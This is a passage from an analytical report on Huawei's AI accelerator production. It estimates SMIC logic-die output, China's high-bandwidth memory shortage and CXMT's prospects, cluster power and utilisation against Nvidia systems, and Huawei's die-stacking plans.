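Even if the line starts on time, it will add little at first. For illustration, 3,000 wafers a month at a yield of 15%, half the simple model's estimate for the Ascend 950 die, would produce about 770,000 of those dies a year, enough for 385,000 accelerators. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At that pace, a wafer that Huali starts in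 December 2026 would become an accelerator in August 2027.

Huawei is also adding two fabs of its own, which could eventually make more chips than comparable lines at SMIC. Nikkei Asia names two Huawei-linked companies in southern China: PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Neither has shown that it can make 7 nm chips in volume.

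### From wafers to Ascend dies

Morgan Stanley's figures put SMIC's output of AI chip wafers at 7,000 a month in 2025 and at most 18,000 a month by 2027. Linear interpolation gives 12,500 a month for 2026. But with an eight-month production cycle, accelerators finished in 2026 come from wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026. The average over that period is closer to 9,000 a month, or 108,000 wafers for the year.

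Suppose half of these carry 910C dies and half carry 950 dies, with a yield of 30% for both:

- 54,000 wafers × 78 dies × 0.30 ≈ 1.3 million dies for the 910C
- 54,000 wafers × 143 dies × 0.30 ≈ 2.3 million dies for the 950

The total is 3.6 million good dies, enough for 1.8 million accelerators. A yield of 15% would give 0.9 million accelerators, and a yield of 45% would give 2.7 million.

The table compares this with other estimates. The Morgan Stanley rows apply the formula to the bank's wafer and yield figures, with 78 dies per wafer and no allowance for the production cycle.

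| Year | Estimate | Logic dies | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | JP Morgan | 0.60–0.65 million from Chinese fabs | |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley's inputs | 2.0 million | up to 1.0 million |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | about 2.5 million from SMIC | 0.8 million finished |
| 2026 | JP Morgan | 0.80–0.85 million from Chinese fabs | |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | up to 1.6 million | |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 3.0 million needed | 1.5 million finished |
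| 2026 | Worked case | 3.6 million | up to 1.8 million |
| 2027 | Morgan Stanley's inputs | 11.8 million | up to 5.9 million |

3DTested relays JP Morgan's count, and Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays Bloomberg's.

Bloomberg's 1.6 million and Epoch AI's 1.5 million aren't directly comparable, because Bloomberg counted dies and Epoch AI counted accelerators with two dies each. Huawei's finished output also includes dies made by TSMC, especially in 2025. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions of Ascend die per month", which is too high, since 20,000 wafers at 78 dies each hold 1.56 million dies before any losses.

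Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2027 depends heavily on yield. If yield stays at 30%, the projected 18,000 wafers a month would produce 5.1 million dies instead of 11.8 million. Raising the yield would therefore add more dies than the increase in wafer starts the bank expects from SMIC between 2025 and 2027 would add at 30%.

Whether wafer supply limits Huawei in 2026 depends on SMIC's true capacity. If Huawei needs 40 million phone processors a year and each wafer yields 295 good dies, those processors take about 11,300 wafers a month. Adding the 9,000 a month for Ascend AI processors brings Huawei's total to slightly more than the monthly capacity of 20,000 wafers that Nikkei's sources reported. If capacity is 60,000, two-thirds of it would remain for other customers.

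Other chip designers complain of a shortage, which suggests that the lines are close to full. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. According to Nikkei Asia, the government helps decide who gets it, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Higher production of Huawei's Ascend chips may therefore mean fewer accelerators from other Chinese companies, so a forecast for Huawei alone can't simply be scaled up to the whole country.

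### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers and suppliers that would otherwise have chosen foreign partners. According to American Affairs, without the controls Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. It expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half its tools made in China. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times go further, saying that domestic substitution is now irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

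SMIC's revenue rose 36% in a year to a record $3.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and then to $3.19 billion in the third, with about 90% coming from China. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and Hua Hong's at 102.8%. SMIC has raised prices several times since December 2025, and designers of advanced chips have no other volume manufacturer in China. Tom's Hardware reports that 60 Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June said their companies planned to raise the share of their accelerator budgets spent on domestic chips from 30% to 46% within 12 months.

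But little of SMIC's growth seems to come from accelerators. Zhao told analysts that the second-quarter surge came mostly from AI-related chips other than CPUs and GPUs, such as power-management chips and parts for optical links. In the third quarter Zhao named power, specialty memory and controller chips. Fabs make most of these chips on older processes, and the AI boom has made such chips scarce worldwide. The ten largest foundries used 88% of their 8-inch capacity in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026), and TSMC is reportedly raising prices too. SMIC would therefore probably have had a good year even without the controls.

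The survey is more relevant because it concerns accelerators, but it measures plans, which Chinese companies can carry out only if the fabs make enough chips. It also reflects Chinese policy as well as American policy. To protect domestic suppliers, Beijing held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 for months after Washington had approved buyers.

The controls have redirected demand to Chinese fabs. An executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei Asia that TSMC and Samsung used to be the default choice and that all designers have now turned to domestic fabs. Those orders pay for the wafers on which SMIC's engineers learn, and Chinese toolmakers' growing market share suggests a similar effect on equipment. In that sense the controls speed up China's shift to domestic suppliers, and the effect could grow as yields improve.

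Export controls also limit how much Chinese fabs can make to meet this demand. SMIC already has buyers for more advanced wafers than it can make, so further orders would add little output until it gets the tools it lacks. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC. Chinese fabs would then probably make fewer accelerators today, but Chinese companies would have more and better ones.

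## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Chinese fabs may have made enough logic dies for 1.8 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. Most accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in November no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

### Why accelerators wait for data

Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but can fetch only 4 trillion bytes per second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, it must do 250 operations with each byte it fetches. During decode for a single user, each one-byte weight is used in only one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does 2 operations per byte and uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

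If 125 users shared each read of the weights, the chip would reach 250 operations per byte. But users can't share the stored results from their own conversations, so long conversations slow the chip down again. In prefill, a 1,000-token prompt uses each weight 1,000 times, or 2,000 operations per byte. The cheaper 950PR needs only 625 operations per byte to stay busy, so its slow memory hardly matters during prefill.

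HBM is fast mainly because it has many data connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in most of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, moves data over 1,024 pins at up to 9.6 billion bits per second each, or about 1.2 terabytes per second in total. An ordinary DDR5 computer memory module has 64 data pins and, even at the highest speed CXMT offers, delivers 64 gigabytes per second, about a nineteenth as much.

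### How manufacturers build a stack

The layers of an HBM stack are DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Manufacturers build a stack roughly like this:

1. The fab makes wafers of DRAM dies, which are larger than ordinary memory dies.
2. It etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry signals and power between the layers.
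3. Engineers test the dies, glue the wafer to a carrier, grind it down to about 50 micrometres and cut it up.
4. A machine stacks 8 or 12 good dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the accelerator.
5. Engineers test the finished stack, and a packaging company mounts it beside the logic die.

SK Hynix, the market leader, uses heat to tack each die in place, then heats the completed stack to finish the joints and fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound. CXMT has chosen the same method, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. The dies are so thin that heat can warp or crack them, and a bad joint can cut off the layers above it.

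None of this requires EUV lithography, and China can still buy many of the tools. For a related stacking technique, Epoch AI finds no export controls on the machines that cut, align and bond the dies, though the tools that fill TSVs with metal are controlled. The controls also cover machines for etching the holes from the American company Lam Research, but not from Japan's Tokyo Electron. A South Korean bonding machine for HBM3 is also restricted, but Patel and colleagues think older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost.

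### Why stacking multiplies losses

If each layer goes on successfully 85% of the time, only 27% of eight-layer stacks will work (0.85⁸). At 95% per layer, 66% will work. For twelve-layer stacks, the figures are 14% and 54%.

A manufacturer can throw out bad dies before stacking, but a bad joint in the eighth layer ruins the seven good dies below it. If 27% of stacks work, the manufacturer uses about 29 dies for each working stack.

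*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 are good and that 70% of the stacks built from them work, which implies a success rate of nearly 96% per layer. The combined yield is about 25%, and perfect stacking would raise it only to 35%. On these figures, CXMT loses more in making the DRAM dies than in stacking them, even though the paper calls stacking the major obstacle.

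If a wafer holds 500 of these dies, a 25% yield would provide about 16 working stacks (500 / 8 × 0.25), enough for four 950DTs at four stacks each. A 70% yield would provide about 44 stacks.

### CXMT's slow start

Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Early reports have been a poor guide to the company's HBM production. In August 2024, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, published by Tom's Hardware, relayed a claim that CXMT was two years early with HBM2, an older generation.

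HBM3 then fell behind schedule. By October 2025 CXMT had delivered samples to Huawei and planned full production for 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產*. It had aimed for the first half of the year, but ZDNet Korea reported in April that it was still ordering only enough materials for samples. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because customers wanted better memory for 2027. The company's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, which DIGITIMES had reported would open by the end of 2025, is now due a year later.

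The 2025 plan was to finish developing HBM3E in 2027, but CXMT has already started risk production, an early run before a process is fully qualified. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

CXMT's HBM3E still lags foreign versions. In October 2026, Reuters reported yields of only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. A source quoted in The Standard, which carried the report, said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory. It has sent customers a revised version intended to improve the yield.

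The report doesn't say which steps the 20% to 30% yield covers. If it covers the whole process, it is consistent with the 25% that Wang and colleagues assumed for HBM3. If it covers only stacking, and only 35% of the dies are good before stacking, the overall yield would be below 11%.

### Who makes Huawei's memory?

Huawei says it has developed its own HBM. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, announced two types in a company conference speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). HiBL 1.0 is a low-cost type for the 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0 is a faster one for the 950DT. Huawei has never said who manufactures them, and it has no memory fab of its own.

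HiBL may not be HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

HiZQ has to be HBM or something very similar, since each of the 950DT's four stacks must deliver 1 terabyte per second. Standard HBM3 reaches only about 0.8 terabytes per second, so with CXMT's current product the 950DT might fall short of its advertised bandwidth unless Huawei's custom design makes up the difference. Huawei lists a 96-gigabyte version of the chip as well as the 144-gigabyte one. Epoch AI infers that the 96-gigabyte version uses stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, and CXMT is more likely to be able to make the eight-layer stacks.

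The other Chinese candidates look weaker. In 2024, Huawei led a group, including the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, that planned to mass-produce HBM2 by 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions*. Jinhua now sells about 90% of its output to Huawei, but that output is DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building a small HBM line since early 2024 but has not confirmed any production.

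Huawei will present a more ambitious HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 4,096 data pins, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, and bonds five layers together as whole wafers. Bad dies can't be discarded before whole wafers are bonded, so even if 85% of the dies on each wafer were good, only 44% of the stacks would consist entirely of good dies. *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (unwire.hk, 2026) says that the maker and the yield are unknown, and that Huawei's next accelerator, the 960DT, will reportedly still get a considerable share of its HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

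### The stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Samsung had sent China 11.4 million HBM stacks, including 7 million in December 2024, between the announcement of the HBM controls and the compliance deadline. They estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks from all sources, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each.

Epoch AI used this figure to work out how much was left for 2026:

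- The 13 million stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, held 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million.
- Huawei's production through 2025 used about 122 million, including stacks lost in packaging.
- The remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, if a fifth of them also fail in packaging.

Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Without more of it, they thought, Huawei would make only about 300,000 Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI estimates actual production at 1.5 million. The difference is partly because the stockpile lasted longer, but mostly because half of these chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered that option unsuitable for leading models. Their forecast that China would make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators is close to Epoch AI's current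 estimate.

### The unofficial trade

Foreign HBM has continued to reach China since the ban, but the quantity is very uncertain. SemiAnalysis accused two Asian distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, of supplying it. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that this had stopped and that both companies' revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggling by treating unusually high monthly revenue at these companies as HBM sales, at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, but calls the result highly speculative. Legitimate sales could also explain the high revenue, and the estimate would miss any other suppliers.

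Grey-market prices are better evidence that China is short of HBM than of how much it gets. According to Reuters' sources, HBM on the grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, and that a broker in Shenzhen quoted a price of about $4,000. If that is for one 24-gigabyte stack, the price is $167 per gigabyte, eleven times what Epoch AI assumes. Much of the difference may be the middlemen's profit. But if the distributors themselves charged even $60 per gigabyte, their revenue would represent only a quarter as much smuggled HBM as Epoch AI estimates.

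### Higher prices for accelerators

Expensive memory has raised the price of Chinese accelerators. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30% and that two smaller companies made similar increases. When asked about the report, Cambricon said it had not announced any price increase, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*.

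The price of the 950PR rose from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 over the year. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT but costs less than a third as much, and the difference gives some idea of how much buyers will pay for fast memory.

Export controls only partly explain these price increases. The 950PR probably contains no true HBM, but its price still rose by a third because ordinary memory is scarce worldwide. The American manufacturer Micron expects memory supply to stay tight beyond 2027.

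### CXMT's profits

The same scarcity brought CXMT a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. That profit doesn't show that CXMT has mastered HBM, since about 99% of its revenue in 2025 came from ordinary memory.

CXMT's recent revenue growth isn't strong evidence of progress even in ordinary memory. Its average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in the three quarters to March 2026, more than quadrupling in nine months. In the last of those quarters, the amount of memory it shipped grew by only 11%. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's DDR5 still costs over 30% more per bit to make than that of its three larger competitors.

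CXMT's growing capacity matters more for AI, because CXMT could convert some of it to HBM. Wang and colleagues forecast:

| End of year | Total wafers a month | For HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT has enough wafers to make much more HBM. Half of its capacity at the end of 2026 would provide HBM for about 6.6 million 950DTs a year, even at a 25% yield and with a fifth of the packages failing. Chinese fabs can't make nearly that many logic dies.

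But switching to HBM is expensive for CXMT. It would have to install TSV and stacking tools. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so HBM would have to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Ordinary memory currently has higher margins too. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing in July 2026 didn't mention HBM.

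High prices and government pressure could change this. Chinese buyers already pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM, so CXMT may be able to charge a lot for its own. State funds also hold well over 30% of CXMT, which gives the government influence over the company. Wang and colleagues already account for government pressure in their forecast, so a faster switch would require more pressure than they expect or better yields.

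### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI uses these wafer figures to estimate how many accelerators Huawei can make. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers need more. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei.

CXMT reaches the rate of 30,000 wafers a month only in December 2026, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Allowing for both cuts the estimate of usable wafers for 2026 from 360,000 to about 90,000. Huawei's share, with XMC's contribution, would be about 76,500 wafers. At 16 stacks per wafer, four stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80%, that is enough for about 240,000 accelerators, the same as Epoch AI's own figure.

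Its full estimate for 2026 is:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About two-thirds of the accelerators with true HBM depend on foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out by the end of the year. The figure of 240,000 chips also looks too high. CXMT was ordering HBM3 materials only for samples in April, and in October it had not begun even limited production of HBM3E. Unless Huawei has an unreported supplier, many of those chips will probably not arrive until 2027.

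Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. That is only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for 2026, which counts memory from all sources. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, the 2028 output would equal 2.8 million H100s.

Smuggling could raise these figures, but it would have to be enormous to raise them substantially. In one scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At $60 per gigabyte, it would cost more than $160 billion.

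Epoch AI expects the shortage to begin easing by 2028, with the weakness of Huawei's chips then accounting for a growing share of its disadvantage against Nvidia. A rough calculation gives a similar date. To equip 1.8 million accelerators a year with 96 gigabytes each, Huawei would need about 48,000 HBM wafers a month at today's yields. If Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's output, CXMT would have to make about 74,000 wafers a month. Under Wang and colleagues' forecast, CXMT would pass that level in mid-2028, and the finished accelerators would follow towards the end of the year. A yield of 50% would halve the wafers needed and bring the date forward to 2027.

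By then, however, each accelerator will need more memory. The 960DT holds up to 288 gigabytes, as much as three of the smaller 950DTs, but Huawei plans to give it only twice the arithmetic performance. If Huawei fits that much memory to most of its new chips, the shortage will last longer.

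## Making up for weaker chips with larger clusters and stacked dies

To make up for SMIC's weaker transistors, Huawei links more accelerators into each system, which it already does in volume. It also plans to stack layers of logic inside each chip, but doesn't expect to do this in the Ascend line until 2030.

### The Ascend range and Nvidia's

| Accelerator | Available | 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
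|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 quadrillion | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 quadrillion | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 quadrillion | at least 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 quadrillion | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | On sale | 13.5 quadrillion | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | about 35 quadrillion | 22 TB/s |

The figures for future Ascends are targets, mostly from Xu's 2025 speech. Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to its *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). The company plans a new generation every year until at least 2029, when the Ascend 980 is due, and expects to keep doubling arithmetic performance.

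Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit format favours Nvidia because the B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the Ascend runs only twice as fast. At 8 bits the B300 is about 4.5 times as fast, and it has only twice the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expected the 4-bit gap to reach roughly 17.5 times in 2027, which matches a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT.

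Chinese buyers can't lawfully import either of those Nvidia chips, so the older H200, which the US government allows Nvidia to sell them, is a more practical comparison. The H200 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as the 950DT and has 20% more memory bandwidth. The 960DT should match the H200's arithmetic speed.

Huawei's chips are also poor value for arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would make their memory bandwidth per dollar equal. But at the price of about $37,000 that Reuters reported in September, the 950DT offers a little over half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and about a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic.

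### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's 72-chip rack

CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that software can treat them as one machine. The chips fill 12 racks, according to *StrataCL* (2026), and the switches that connect them take up another four. Nvidia's NVL72 fits 72 Blackwell chips into a single rack.

Huawei doesn't publish the system's total power. SemiAnalysis estimated it in April 2025 at about 559 kilowatts (kW), against 145 kW for Nvidia's rack.

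| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (GB200) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion | 1.7 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.4 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per quadrillion operations per second | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's system is faster in total but uses 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. It uses only 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth, so it is better suited to decode than to prefill or training.

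China can easily afford the electricity. Enough Nvidia racks to do 300 quadrillion operations per second would draw about 242 kW, which is 317 kW less than Huawei's system. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power costs about $220,000 a year, or less than $600 per chip. If all 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 drew as much power as a 910C does in CloudMatrix, they would need 2.2 gigawatts. The wind and solar plants that China added in 2025 supply about 30 times as much.

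But larger clusters need more chips as well as more electricity. Huawei needs about 230 of its 910C chips to match the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia rack. Those chips contain about 460 logic dies and over 1,800 HBM stacks, compared with 144 dies and 576 stacks in the Nvidia rack.

### The newest SuperPoDs

Huawei calls its linked systems SuperPoDs. It had deployed more than 1,000 of the 384-chip type by September 2026, up from 300 a year earlier.

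Huawei's next systems are smaller than it first announced. In 2025 Xu promised 8,192 chips for the 950 generation and 15,488 for the 960. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reports that the 960 system raises the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096. Epoch AI describes the 8,192-chip version as eight groups of 1,024, so Huawei may be selling single groups for now.

With 4,096 chips, the Atlas 960E SuperPoD performs 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, about as much as 4,000 H100s. Huawei has not said how much power it uses. If each 960 needs as much as a 910C does in CloudMatrix, the system would draw 6 megawatts, or 0.75 kW per quadrillion operations per second. If each needs twice as much, that would rise to 1.5 kW. A rack of B300s would need about 0.45 kW for the same throughput, assuming that it draws 145 kW like the older rack. In 4-bit arithmetic, seven racks of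 Rubin, with a total of 504 chips, would outperform the SuperPoD.

Much of the power goes into moving data. Copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so large systems need optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Huawei's new optical parts sit a few centimetres from the accelerator and replace 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei says this saves over 550 kW, roughly what a CloudMatrix 384 consumes.

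### Why linked chips spend time waiting

Developers divide the training of a large model among chips in several ways at once, and each way produces its own traffic:

- In data parallelism, groups of chips process different examples and must add up their corrections to the weights after every step.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share one matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results in every layer.
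- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds different layers and has to wait for the previous group's output.
- In expert parallelism, chips send each token to whichever chips hold the experts it needs.

Splitting work across more chips usually gives each chip a smaller piece and requires more messages between chips. Nvidia's rack and CloudMatrix 384 both let every chip communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI, so distant chips share links that can become congested. Each chip can send data into the network at the advertised 1 terabyte per second, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

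Engineers measure the result as utilisation, the share of a system's peak arithmetic that goes into the model:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token / peak operations per second

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 20 billion weights per token needs about 120 billion operations per token. CloudMatrix 384 could train such a model on at most 2.5 million tokens per second. If it processes 500,000 per second, its utilisation is 20%.

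Huawei says that communication takes over 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. It also says a 100,000-chip cluster would achieve 2.75 times the utilisation if it were built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers. The 2.75 figure comes from a simulation and looks optimistic, because removing a 40% delay would speed up training by only 1.67 times (1 / 0.6). For communication savings alone to produce the full gain, the ordinary cluster would have to spend 64% of its time on communication.

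Faults add to the waiting, because one failed chip can stop a whole training run. If each chip, with its share of the network, fails once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a fault every 4.4 hours. If restarting and repeating lost work takes half an hour per fault, the cluster loses 11% of its time. Under the same assumptions, a cluster of 30,000 weaker chips has a fault every 1.5 hours and loses about a third of its time. Operators reduce the loss by saving their progress often and keeping spare chips ready. Huawei says its new optics double the time between faults and keep the 960E available 99.8% of the time, but it has published no long-term records from customers.

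### Utilisation measured on Ascend

Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% utilisation for a model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. More recent results on the 910C vary widely. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.1% utilisation for a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 chips, with 31.4% of each step taken up by communication that the system couldn't overlap with arithmetic.

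*SLAI T-Rex* shows how much depends on tuning. When DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro was trained further with a publicly available set-up, utilisation was 11.67% and communication took 52.2% of the devices' time. Memory was part of the problem. The two dies in a 910C have 64 gigabytes each, and software usually treats them as separate devices, so the team initially had to split each large multiplication four ways. It later reduced this to two for the attention layers. It also kept the optimiser states, running averages that training uses to set the size of each weight's adjustment, in the servers' ordinary memory until the chips needed them. The team merged many small programs into larger ones and had an AI agent rewrite the slowest. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, equivalent to having 2.9 times as many chips at the original rate.

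Sending tokens to experts took only 14.5% of the communication time. This supports Epoch AI's view that large Huawei systems suit mixture-of-experts models, whose traffic is mostly small messages.

Nvidia clusters also have low utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on a version of the B300, or 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. But each of those chips has almost three times the peak 16-bit performance of a 910C:

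| Training run | Utilisation | 16-bit peak per chip | Delivered per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, on B300 | 21% | 2,250 trillion/s | about 470 trillion/s |
| SLAI T-Rex, on 910C | 34.22% | about 780 trillion/s | about 270 trillion/s |
| Sun and colleagues, on 910C | 19.1% | about 780 trillion/s | about 150 trillion/s |

The Nvidia chip therefore did 1.8 to 3.2 times as much useful work. The models differ, and teams are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, so three runs can't establish a typical ratio. The runs do show that well-tuned Ascend clusters can keep their chips as busy as some Nvidia clusters do.

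### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

In May 2026 Huawei announced what it calls the tau scaling law. Engineers use tau as a symbol for delay, and Huawei applies it to the time signals and data take at every level, from a single transistor to a whole cluster. The "law" is a design goal rather than an observed regularity. Ahmad and Wagner say engineers outside Huawei call this approach system-technology co-optimisation. Huawei says it has already made 381 chips on this principle over six years, so the name covers a lot of ordinary engineering.

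With LogicFolding, Huawei wants to split a large block of logic between two dies, place them face to face and join their copper pads directly, a technique called hybrid bonding. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across a flat chip. This could let the chip run faster, because its slowest signal path limits its speed.

Folding a square block into two layers halves its footprint and shortens its sides by 29%. The delay of a simple wire grows with the square of its length, so the delay across the block would fall by half. The real gain is smaller, partly because designers already break up long wires with buffers, small circuits that refresh the signal. Folding also lets them remove some of those buffers, which saves space and power.

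Huawei's first folded product is its 2026 phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. Its top clock speed is 3.1 gigahertz, 13% above the previous chip's. At equal performance it needs 0.9 volts instead of 1.1, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. The lower voltage alone would cut power by 33%, and Huawei reports a total saving of 41%. These are the company's own measurements. The chip is also weak evidence that Huawei can split a large block of logic, because its second die, which holds cache and other circuits, resembles the stacked cache AMD already sells.

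An accelerator would be much harder to fold into two layers than a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Stacking also worsens the yield problem of large dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies will. If the fab bonds whole wafers, it can't discard bad dies first, so about half of the phone stacks would work but fewer than 2% of the large ones.

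The Ascend 950's 400 mm² die is a fairer test. At the same defect density, 35% of those dies would work, and about 12% of two-die stacks would. Splitting the same circuit across two 200 mm² layers would keep the yield at 35%, before bonding losses, because the total area stays the same. Yield falls sharply only when Huawei uses the second layer to add logic.

Huawei could avoid some of that loss by testing individual dies before bonding them. TechSoda reports that Huawei chose to bond whole wafers because the machines for bonding individual dies are under strict export controls. Epoch AI lists those machines as uncontrolled, and notes that Besi, their leading maker, got 45% of its sales from China by the end of 2025. Export controls therefore seem unlikely to be the reason.

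### The density target for 2031

Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. TSMC plans to start volume production of such a process in 2028, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

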